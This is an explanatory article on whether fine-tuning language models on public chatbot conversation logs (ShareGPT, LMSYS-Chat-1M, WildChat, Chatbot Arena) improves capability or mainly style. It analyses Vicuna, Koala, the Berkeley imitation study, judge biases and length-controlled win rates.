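# Measured capability gains from training language models on real user conversations

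## What conversation logs contain and how a gain is measured

A conversation log records what a real person asked a chatbot, what the chatbot answered, and whatever the person wrote next. Companies that run chatbots hold enormous numbers of these logs and mostly keep them private. A few collections are public, and since 2023 researchers have used them to train other language models, often much smaller than the chatbot that wrote the original answers. The trained models usually score better on some tests afterwards. Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether these models become more capable or mainly learn to imitate the chatbot's style.

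### From base model to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. A base model continues text instead of answering it, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in one or two further stages, which *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes as fine-tuning on instructions and then, optionally, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

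In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gives the model a request and a finished answer, then adjusts the model to make each token of that answer more probable. This training does not reward other answers, even equally good ones. When another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the finished answers, researchers call the procedure imitation and the other model the teacher.

Preference training starts from comparisons. Someone, or some model, has looked at two answers to one request and marked the better one. Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number $r$. The numbers should predict the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

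$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to give answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the assistant from drifting far from that model.

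### What one conversation offers a trainer

In an invented exchange, a user asks a chatbot for the capitals of Brazil, Peru and Chile, one per line and nothing else. The chatbot opens with a cheerful sentence, then lists Rio de Janeiro, Lima and Santiago in bold, with a remark about each. The user replies that the capital of Brazil is Brasília and that they wanted only the names.

The request is evidence of what people want from a chatbot, in their own words. A trainer can keep the request, discard the logged answer and have a better model write a new one, called a regenerated answer. Plain SFT would copy the logged answer, including the wrong capital and the bold type. In the follow-up, the user points out both faults. A trainer could use the logged answer as the rejected half of a preference pair and have a model write the preferred half using the user's correction.

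About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn (a request and its answer), so most contain no follow-up. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, used a language model to classify the follow-ups in samples from three corpora. The model labeled at least one follow-up as an attempt to retry or revise the earlier task in 19.5% of the WildChat conversations, 18.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 33.1% of those from ShareGPT. A retry may reflect a change of mind rather than a complaint, and dissatisfied users who give up leave no follow-up to learn from.

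### The corpora

ShareGPT began in December 2022 as a browser extension by the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston. It turned a ChatGPT conversation into a link that others could open, according to the Voicebot.ai news article *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*. People chose what to share, so the collection presumably leans towards conversations they thought worth showing. There is also no single ShareGPT dataset, so two papers that report training on ShareGPT may have used rather different data. LMSYS, a research group that grew out of several universities, gathered about 70,000 conversations for the model it describes in *Vicuna* (2023). Zhao and colleagues counted 94,145 in their copy, and the snapshot that Suh and Chang used held 76,920.

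LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from LMSYS's website, where anyone could talk to 25 models for free between April and August 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that the site's default model was Vicuna, and that Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter version wrote the answers in 490,712 of the million conversations, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. A model fine-tuned on the whole corpus therefore learns largely to imitate a small open model from 2023. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged this problem but noted that the requests are useful on their own, since other models can answer them again.

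WildChat has much stronger teacher models. Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and required users to agree to the publication of their transcripts before starting. Collection for the first full release ran from April 2023 to May 2024. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers in about 76% of the conversations and GPT-4 models in about 24%. An early slice of WildChat has a different mix of teachers from a late one, because the GPT-4 service was down from July to October 2023 for lack of budget, then handled more conversations than the GPT-3.5-Turbo service from January 2024.

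Zhao and colleagues compared the three corpora with one tokenizer:

| | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 94,145 | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Users (estimated) | unknown | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Turns per conversation | 3.51 | 2.02 | 2.54 |
| Tokens per user message | 94 | 70 | 296 |
| Tokens per chatbot answer | 348 | 216 | 441 |
| Languages | 41 | 65 | 68 |
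| English share of turns | 92% | 78% | 53% |

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The standard deviation of WildChat's user messages is 1,609 tokens, over five times the mean, so a minority of very long messages, probably pasted documents, raises the average. The language counts depend on the detector and the cut-off. Zheng and colleagues found 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while the table lists 65. The user counts are estimated from IP addresses.

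The WildChat service kept running, and a later release, WildChat-4.8M, covers about 4.8 million conversations up to July 2025. The public version holds about 3.2 million of them after a filter for toxic content. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini wrote 90% of the responses, so the teacher models are newer than in the first release. But only 1,016,665 conversations remained after the researchers removed duplicates, non-English text and everything already in the first WildChat, and a filter for frequently repeated phrases cut that to 247,830. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, trace much of the repetition to what looks like automated use, with many prompts built on identical templates for translation and similar tasks. They also found that WildChat's users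 resemble the heaviest users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot more than its ordinary ones.

Chatbot Arena, also run by LMSYS, logs users' votes as well as their conversations. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users by January 2024, with an average of 1.3 turns per conversation and 95 tokens per prompt. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by the spring of 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Only part of this data is public. An early release held 33,000 conversations, and a later one holds 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M also includes Arena conversations, but without the votes. Each record that includes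 the vote is already a preference pair. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a score to each model rather than each answer.

Real users' messages differ across the corpora. Suh and Chang trained a simple classifier to guess which of seven conversation datasets a conversation came from, with the chatbot's answers hidden. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. A model that improves by training on one corpus's requests may therefore not improve on requests from another.

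### Two ways of marking a test

In a judge-scored benchmark, a strong language model or, far less often, a person rates an answer or compares it with a rival answer. One MT-Bench item asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then, in a second turn, for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. There is no single correct blog post, so the score depends partly on the judge's taste.

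An answer-scored benchmark uses an answer key or a program to check each result. A question in the format of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, might be "Which city is the capital of Brazil?", with the options Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo, Brasília and Salvador. The model scores a point for choosing Brasília, and putting the answer in bold type doesn't raise its score.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Who or what marks it |
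|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Answer 80 two-turn requests, among them writing, coding and mathematics | GPT-4 gives 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Answer 805 instructions typical of a public chatbot demo | GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own |
| Arena-Hard | Answer 500 demanding requests from Chatbot Arena | A strong model compares each answer with a fixed model's |
| IFEval | Obey checkable instructions, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas | A program |
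| MMLU | Choose among four options in 57 academic and professional subjects | An answer key |
| MMLU-Pro | Choose among up to ten options, with more reasoning per question | An answer key |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions that people typed into Google | Reference answers taken from Wikipedia |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions | A program that runs them |

Arena-Hard grew out of an earlier set of 200 requests. To select those, Zheng and colleagues had three models rate how well each request would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness, and kept the ones that all three rated at least 9 out of 10. Natural Questions measures a model's recall when testers give it no documents to consult. This makes it a useful check on imitation, since a model can copy the style of a better-informed model without having its knowledge.

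Judge-scored tests are useful because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, questions with fixed answers miss the open-ended way people use chatbots, and many complex tasks have no definitive answer. The weakness of these tests is that judges respond to surface features. This matters more than usual for models trained on logs, because surface features are what a model can most easily copy from a teacher.

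### Taking length out of a win rate

Length is the best-documented surface feature. AlpacaEval reports a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told a GPT-4 model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

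Their correction asks what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. First they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, with $\Delta$ as the length of $m$'s answer minus the length of $b$'s:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

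The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the two models. The middle term is the effect of length, and the tanh flattens it so that extra words count for less and less once an answer is much longer than the other. The last term accounts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. The second step is to remove the length term, recompute the probability for every instruction, and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate.

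Suppose, for example, that on some instruction the two quality terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is +0.8. The judge then prefers the tested model with a probability of logistic(0.4), about 60%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), about 40%, so the apparent win becomes a loss.

On the GPT-4 model from the experiment above, the correction narrowed the spread from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Some sensitivity to length remains, as Claude 2.1 still scored 18.2% when told to be concise and 30.3% when told to be detailed. Part of that gap may be legitimate, because a very short answer can leave out something the user needed. The more serious limit is that the standard score corrects only for length, so any preference the judge has for headings, bullet points or a confident tone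 still affects the result.

### Style, capability and the cases in between

Style is the form of an answer: its length, layout, tone and wording. Capability is the questions a model can answer correctly and the tasks it can carry out. In the exchange about capitals, the cheerful opening and the bold type are style, and the wrong answer, Rio de Janeiro, is a failure of capability.

The instruction to give only the names is harder to classify. It concerns form, but the user asked for it and a program could check whether the answer complies, so following it counts as capability. A higher IFEval score counts as capability for the same reason, even though many of IFEval's instructions are about layout. A model that writes bare lists for every request would also pass this item, but it has learned a style. Testing whether the form of the answer changes with the request distinguishes the capability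 from the style.

Similarly, a model needs some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones to add "I may be wrong" mostly to the wrong ones, whereas adding it to every answer only changes the tone.

A third borderline case is a base model that has learned from its training text that Brasília is the capital of Brazil but replies with more questions when asked for the capital. After fine-tuning, it gives the answer because it has become better at following requests, not because it has learned more geography. Testers can partly separate gains in request-following from gains in knowledge by putting a few solved examples before the question, which shows even a base model what to do. Most published MMLU scores for base models use five such examples ("5-shot"). Better request-following is a less likely explanation for a gain on 5-shot MMLU, though fine-tuning can still make a model better at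 using what it has already learned.

### What a claim of gain needs

A score can rise after training on logs for several reasons, and the first thing to check is the starting model. Zheng and colleagues measured the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, at 3.95 on MT-Bench, and Meta's chat version at 6.27. A log-trained model that scored 5 would be clearly better than the base model but clearly worse than the chat version. Almost any reasonable set of questions and answers turns a base model into a better chatbot, so a gain over a base model is weak evidence that logs in particular help. A gain over an assistant that has already had good fine-tuning is much harder to get and more informative.

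The same teacher model also has to write the answers in both datasets being compared. If a model trained on WildChat beats one trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the reason may be that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote better answers than Vicuna. To test whether real requests help, an experimenter would have one model answer both the real requests and a comparison set, such as requests that another model invented, and then train a separate model on each set.

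Whether two datasets are the same size depends on whether conversations or tokens are counted. Multiplying the averages in the corpus table gives about 1,870 tokens per conversation for WildChat, 1,550 for ShareGPT and 580 for LMSYS-Chat-1M. Ten thousand WildChat conversations therefore contain more than three times as much text as ten thousand from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Matching the datasets by tokens instead would give them different numbers of distinct requests, so careful researchers have to choose between matching conversations and matching tokens, and report which they chose.

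Last, the test questions must not be in the training set. People sometimes paste exam questions into chatbots, and Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench. Searching for exact copies removes the worst of this overlap but misses paraphrases. A subtler overlap arises when the test and the training data come from the same site, as with Arena-Hard and the Arena logs. Even if no question appears in both, the trained model can have an advantage because it has practised on the same kind of request from the same kind of user. The gain is then real for those requests but may shrink on others. WildChat has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues held back 14,743 conversations to build a test called WildBench, so the training and test conversations are separate but still come from the same population of users.

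## Vicuna and Koala: the first models trained on ShareGPT

In the spring of 2023, two groups fine-tuned LLaMA models, which Meta had released to researchers that February, on conversations from ShareGPT. LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published Koala at about the same time. Both groups wanted to know how close a small model could come to ChatGPT by imitating it.

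### How LMSYS trained Vicuna

LMSYS took its roughly 70,000 conversations, removed inappropriate and low-quality ones, and split long ones into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. It then ran supervised fine-tuning on LLaMA, training the model to reproduce only the chatbot's messages. The users' messages served as context and were not used as feedback.

Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight GPUs. It cost about $300, partly because LMSYS rented cheap cloud machines that the provider could reclaim at any moment. The 7-billion-parameter version cost about $140. These figures exclude the 135,000 GPU-hours Meta used to pre-train LLaMA-13B and OpenAI's spending on the chatbot that wrote the answers.

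### Where the 90% came from

LMSYS claimed in its announcement that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, LMSYS had GPT-4 write test questions and chose 80 of them, ten in each of eight categories such as role-play, rough estimation and coding. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer to each question alongside a rival model's and scored both out of 10, and LMSYS added up the scores. One of the rivals was Alpaca, a Stanford model fine-tuned from LLaMA on 52,000 short exchanges that an older OpenAI model had generated.

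| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna-13B's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (base model) | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Dividing 638 by 693 gives 92%. On average, GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 8.0 and ChatGPT's 8.7.

This percentage is hard to interpret because the scale has no meaningful zero. LLaMA-13B, which has no assistant training and often fails to answer the question, still has a total equal to 74% of ChatGPT's. That comparison is loose because the two totals come from different pairings, and Vicuna's own total varies between 638 and 704 depending on the rival. Vicuna's 92% doesn't mean that it could do 92% of what ChatGPT could do; GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer outright on 55% of the questions.

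LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote and warned that GPT-4 was not good at judging coding and mathematics. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) later measured how often GPT-4 misjudged mathematics answers. GPT-4 compared LLaMA-13B's and Vicuna-13B's answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and was then shown its own solution.

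The order of the answers also affected GPT-4's verdicts. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on Vicuna's 80 questions. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to ChatGPT on 51.3% of them when Vicuna's answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second, and 37 of the 80 verdicts changed with the order. Vicuna's win rate over Alpaca, by contrast, was 92.5% in both orders. GPT-4 could therefore reliably tell Vicuna from Alpaca, but this evidence suggests it could not determine how close Vicuna was to ChatGPT.

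The choice of questions had a similar effect. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, also reports tournaments between chatbots, scored with Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna-13B scored 974 and ChatGPT 966 on the same 80 questions. On 953 questions from another source, Vicuna-13B scored 936 and ChatGPT 1,015.

Chatbot Arena's blind votes are better evidence, because they cover whatever users chose to ask. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gives Elo ratings based on 42,000 votes: 1,130 for GPT-3.5-Turbo (the model behind ChatGPT), 1,061 for Vicuna-13B, 930 for Alpaca-13B and 826 for LLaMA-13B. By the Elo formula, Vicuna should win about 40% of its contests against GPT-3.5-Turbo that don't end in a tie, and about 79% of those against LLaMA-13B, its base model. Fine-tuning that cost $300 therefore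 produced a large gain in user preference.

The remaining gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT varied by category. When Zheng and colleagues compared models on MT-Bench, Vicuna-13B's average win rate in the humanities was 47.5%, not far below GPT-3.5's 53.8%, but in mathematics it was 18.0% against 63.8%. Training on ChatGPT's answers had brought Vicuna close to ChatGPT on questions that call for a well-organised explanation, but it was still far behind on questions with one right answer.

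### Koala and the value of extra data

In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley trained two versions of LLaMA-13B to test whether ChatGPT's answers were enough by themselves. They started with 60,000 ShareGPT conversations and removed duplicate requests and anything not in English, which left about 30,000. They trained Koala-Distill on these and on a public set of 24,000 questions with answers from both ChatGPT and people. People wrote about 60,000 of the 87,000 answers in the public set, so even Koala-Distill did not learn purely from ChatGPT.

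Koala-All was trained on the same data plus about 355,000 examples from open datasets. These included Alpaca's training data, grade-school mathematics, and several collections in which people had marked one of two answers as better. The researchers kept both answers and labeled each as helpful or unhelpful. At test time, they asked the model for helpful answers.

About 100 crowd workers then compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The answers were to two sets of 180 requests, one from Alpaca's own test and one of real requests people had posted online. Koala-All roughly matched Alpaca on Alpaca's test. On the real requests, the workers preferred Koala-All to Alpaca in nearly half the cases and rated it as good or better in 70%. Koala-All also matched or beat ChatGPT in more than half the cases.

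Geng and colleagues had expected Koala-All to beat Koala-Distill, but the workers slightly preferred Koala-Distill on both sets, though the researchers thought the difference might not be significant. They concluded that ChatGPT's dialogues were good enough that adding a much larger amount of open data helped little. This conclusion rests on crowd workers' preferences. The researchers had removed coding requests from the real-request set because their raters could not reliably review the answers, which also removed some of the requests where a fluent but wrong answer is easiest to detect. They also noted that the real requests resemble Koala's training data more than Alpaca's, so part of Koala's win over Alpaca may come from training on similar questions.

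Koala made false statements in a highly confident tone, and the Koala team suggested that small models might pick up a larger model's confidence before its accuracy. Several of them soon tested this at Berkeley in a controlled experiment, which found no gain on answer-scored tests. Koala's own MMLU score is consistent with the suggestion. LMSYS's leaderboard lists Koala-13B at 44.7, below untuned LLaMA-13B at 47.0, and Vicuna-13B at 52.1. Both Koala and Vicuna were trained on ShareGPT, but Koala used less of it and a lot of other data, so the two scores alone can't show which difference was responsible.

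### How much ShareGPT data does a model need?

Zheng and colleagues varied the amount of ShareGPT data directly. They made three training sets from a collection that had by then grown to 125,000 conversations after cleaning. "All" was the whole collection, "single" kept only the first turn of each conversation, and "selected" had about 3,000 conversations. The table also reports the fraction of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model chooses the true answer over a popular misconception.

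| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU (5-shot) | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 0.26 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (single) | 184 million | 44.1 | 0.30 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 0.26 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 0.30 | 4.53 |
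| Vicuna-13B (all) | 370 million | 52.1 | 0.35 | 6.39 |

MMLU scores rose by 11.9 points for the 7B model and 5.1 points for the 13B model. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so neither gain is likely to be due to a lucky choice of questions, though each row of the table appears to come from a single training run.

The 7B rows allow a split of each gain into the part that the selected conversations were enough to produce and the part that needed the full collection:

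| Test | Gain with 3,000 selected conversations | Further gain with the full collection | Share reached with the first 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +2.1 | +9.8 | 18% |
| TruthfulQA | +0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |
| MT-Bench | +3.21 | +0.05 | 98% |

Training on just over 1% of the text produced nearly all of the improvement in GPT-4's ratings, but more than four fifths of the MMLU gain appeared only when the rest was included. Zheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model can quickly learn a style GPT-4 rates highly from a small, high-quality dataset, while its MMLU score improves with more data.

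However, the comparison changed more than the number of conversations. Zheng and colleagues took only conversations with at least three turns written by GPT-4, sorted them into 3,000 clusters by similarity, and kept the most central one from each. They also trained on this set for five passes instead of three. A random 3,000 might have done worse on MT-Bench, and the model trained on the selected set may have needed fewer conversations because a better model had written the answers.

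Alpaca-7B is a useful comparison because its training set has about the same number of tokens as the selected conversations. It scored higher than the model trained on those conversations on MMLU (40.1 against 37.3) but much lower on MT-Bench (4.54 against 5.95). Its training answers average 65 tokens, compared with 343 in the selected conversations. The teacher models and the number of distinct requests also differ, so answer length can't explain the whole MT-Bench gap, but whatever made the selected conversations so good for MT-Bench did not help with MMLU.

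Going from "single" to "all" adds everything after the first exchange, which doubles the text. Surprisingly, this raised MMLU by 3.0 points but left MT-Bench unchanged, even though half of the answers MT-Bench scores are replies to a follow-up. On LMSYS's leaderboard, Vicuna-7B's score drops from 6.69 on the first turn to 5.30 on the second, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's drops only from 8.08 to 7.81.

Part of Vicuna's MT-Bench gain comes from doing what the user asked, not just from style. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B both correctly state that the money supply increases when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. Asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeats phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna gives three distinct examples. GPT-4 called Vicuna's answer accurate, even though one of its examples is that mortgage rates may go up,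 and bond purchases normally push rates down.

### What the MMLU gain might be

The obvious explanation for a higher MMLU score is that ChatGPT's answers taught the model facts, but the conversations may also have contained some of the test questions. LMSYS had no plan to release its data, and Zheng and colleagues don't mention searching for benchmark questions when they describe how they cleaned it. A few exam papers pasted in by users could explain part of the gain, though nobody has shown that they did.

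A model can also get better at MMLU without knowing more. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) reports that training Llama 2 7B on MMLU's official training questions raised its score from 42.95 to 51.61, while its score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, fell from 72.52 to 61.87. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that those training questions deal mainly with reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The model had probably learned more about taking such a test than about its subjects. ShareGPT is much less like an exam, so it is less clear that this explanation applies to Vicuna.

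The pattern across model sizes makes it more plausible. LMSYS's leaderboard also includes a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna, and *QLoRA* gives MMLU scores for LLaMA fine-tuned on FLAN v2, a large collection of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. FLAN v2 contains no ChatGPT conversations.

| LLaMA size | Untuned | Vicuna (ShareGPT) | FLAN v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 35.2 | 47.1 | 44.5 |
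| 13B | 47.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 |
| 33B | 57.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 |

The scores come from two teams, but their figures for the untuned 7B and 13B models agree to within 0.1. On MMLU, fine-tuning on ShareGPT did about as much for the two larger models as fine-tuning on FLAN v2 did, and in both cases the gain shrinks quickly as the model grows. As chatbots the two 13B models were nothing alike. On the Vicuna questions, *QLoRA* puts the FLAN v2 model at 47.0% of ChatGPT's score and Vicuna at 94.9%. (The Vicuna row in that table is identical to another model's, so one of them may be a copying error.)

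It seems more likely that the smaller models had been bad at using what they already knew on a multiple-choice test, and that a lot of fine-tuning on either dataset mostly fixed this, than that ChatGPT's answers passed on its knowledge. If they had, the 33B model should have benefited too, since it started 12 points behind GPT-3.5's score of 70.0, but it gained only 1.4 points.

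## The Berkeley experiment on imitating ChatGPT

Claims like Vicuna's 90% persuaded many people in the technology industry that commercial chatbots would soon have no advantage over free ones. In May 2023, Koala's seven authors and one new colleague at Berkeley tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the amount of data and the size of the base model, and measured the results with human ratings and benchmarks that score answers for correctness.

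### Broad and task-specific imitation

Broad imitation aims to make a new model behave like the teacher whatever the user asks, while task-specific imitation only tries to match the teacher on one kind of task, such as judging whether a tweet is positive. Broad imitation is harder because the training requests have to cover a very wide range, and the model has to handle new requests as the teacher would.

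For broad imitation, Gudibande and colleagues built a dataset called ShareGPT-Mix. Its largest part was about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, which remained from about 90,000 after they removed duplicate requests and non-English text. They added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a public set of questions that Koala had also used, and 10,000 exchanges from two Discord servers with ChatGPT bots. The requests were varied. On average, a request's wording overlapped by 8% with the most similar other request in the dataset, compared with 61% in a well-known collection of academic language tasks. Of 50 ShareGPT requests the researchers sorted by hand, about 31% asked for a piece of writing, 16% were general questions and 16% were about coding.

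For task-specific imitation, the researchers chose Natural Questions, a test made up of factual questions that people typed into Google. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from its validation set, such as who owns the rights to the song "Baby Shark" (SmartStudy). They showed ChatGPT five of these pairs at a time and asked for similar ones until they had 6,000. ChatGPT invented both the questions and the answers, so this dataset contains no requests from real users.

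The base models were GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA. Each learned to reproduce only ChatGPT's messages, in one pass through 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

### High ratings and flat test scores

Seventy-one crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 requests. Three workers judged each pair of answers, shown in random order without model names, and either chose the better one or called them equal. The majority decided. To keep training requests out of the test, the researchers dropped any request whose wording overlapped by more than 20% with a training example.

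The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and preferred ChatGPT's answer in the other 30% or so of comparisons. The 70% includes ties, so the imitation model may have won more often than ChatGPT, less often or equally often. An exact copy of ChatGPT would score 50% if the workers never called a tie, and 70% if they called one in 40% of comparisons.

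Adding training data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model did improve them. GPT-4's ratings on the same requests showed both trends and favored ChatGPT slightly more.

As in the Koala evaluation, the researchers removed coding requests, which probably raised the imitation models' ratings. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B won 36.9% of its coding comparisons on average and GPT-3.5 won 55.0%, a much larger difference than in the humanities. The 70% therefore applies to English requests that a non-specialist can judge, not to code.

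On the answer-scored benchmarks, by contrast, the 13B model's scores stayed close to those of untuned LLaMA-13B or fell below them as the training data grew to 150 million tokens, and ChatGPT remained far ahead. The researchers tested the models on MMLU with five solved examples, HumanEval with none, and Natural Questions. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), adds GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics problems, with the same outcome. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that MMLU scores rose for Vicuna, which LMSYS trained on more conversations and for three passes.

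The flat MMLU score is the cleanest of these results. The researchers took the answer letter, out of four, to which the model gave the highest probability, so becoming chattier did not lower its score.

The learning rate schedule makes the downward slopes harder to interpret. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, rose from zero to 0.002 over the first 1,000 steps. That maximum is high for fine-tuning and may be a misprint. Each step covered 32 blocks of up to 2,048 tokens, so the rise took about 65 million tokens. If these settings applied throughout, a model trained on 20 million tokens would have stopped after about 300 steps, before the rate reached a third of its maximum. A model trained on 150 million tokens would have reached the maximum and continued for nearly 1,300 more steps. Models trained on more data would therefore also have been exposed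 to higher learning rates, which could damage what they had learned in pre-training regardless of what the data contained.

### What happened on Natural Questions

Broad and task-specific imitation differ most on Natural Questions. The last column below is each change in score divided by the gap between the untuned model's score and ChatGPT's.

| Model | Training data | Score | Share of the gap closed |
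|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 17 | |
| LLaMA-7B | ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | −50% |
| LLaMA-7B | 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 36% |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 20 | |
| LLaMA-13B | ShareGPT-Mix | 15 | −45% |
| LLaMA-13B | 6,000 targeted questions | 27 | 64% |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | |

The 13B model started 11 points behind ChatGPT. Training on the targeted questions raised its score by 7 points, while training on the much larger ShareGPT-Mix dataset lowered it by 5.

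It is unclear whether the researchers ran this test 3-shot or zero-shot. They call it 3-shot when describing their methods but zero-shot in the caption to these scores. The 2024 version has the same inconsistency.

The difference matters because an answer has to match the reference exactly. If the reference is "Frank Sinatra", a correct sentence containing his name scores zero. The 3-shot prompt, which appears in full in the 2024 version, asks for one or two words and gives examples. Without it, a model trained on ChatGPT's long replies might easily give the right answer in the wrong form. Some of the drop from 20 to 15 could then come from a change of format rather than a loss of knowledge.

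In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, who developed the models, report untuned scores on the same benchmark of 16.8 for the 7B model and 20.1 for the 13B model with no examples, and 22.0 and 28.1 with five. The Berkeley scores of 17 and 20 match the zero-shot figures, but that isn't conclusive because scores also depend on details of the set-up. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), an independent comparison of language models, reports 17.6 and 20.8 with one example. It also reports a score of only 25.1 for untuned LLaMA-7B on 5-shot MMLU, ten points below the figure Zheng and colleagues report.

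If the table does show zero-shot scores, the 6,000 questions used in the targeted training apparently did little more than show the models what kind of answer to give. The training brought the two models to 22 and 27, while the untuned models reach 22.0 and 28.1 with five examples in the prompt, too few to teach them the answers to thousands of unrelated questions. If the test was 3-shot, the untuned models already had examples to follow, so format is a weaker explanation for the gain.

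Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on some of the benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. ChatGPT might then also have reproduced real test questions when the researchers asked it to invent similar ones. They describe checking the crowd workers' requests for overlap, but not these 6,000 questions.

### A summarization test with a different result

In the 2024 version, the researchers repeated the comparison on summaries of news articles. For the targeted data, they had ChatGPT summarize 200,000 passages from a dataset of Reddit posts. They measured ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

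| LLaMA size | Untuned | ShareGPT-Mix | Targeted summaries | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 22.2 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 |
| 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation improved summarization. Training on ShareGPT-Mix closed 37% of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and 27% for the 13B model, while training on the targeted summaries closed 40% and 51%. For the 7B model, general conversations were nearly as useful as a dataset made for summarization. Gudibande and colleagues call the improvement slight. They kept their earlier statement that ShareGPT-Mix produced no improvement on any benchmark they measured, although their summarization scores contradict it.

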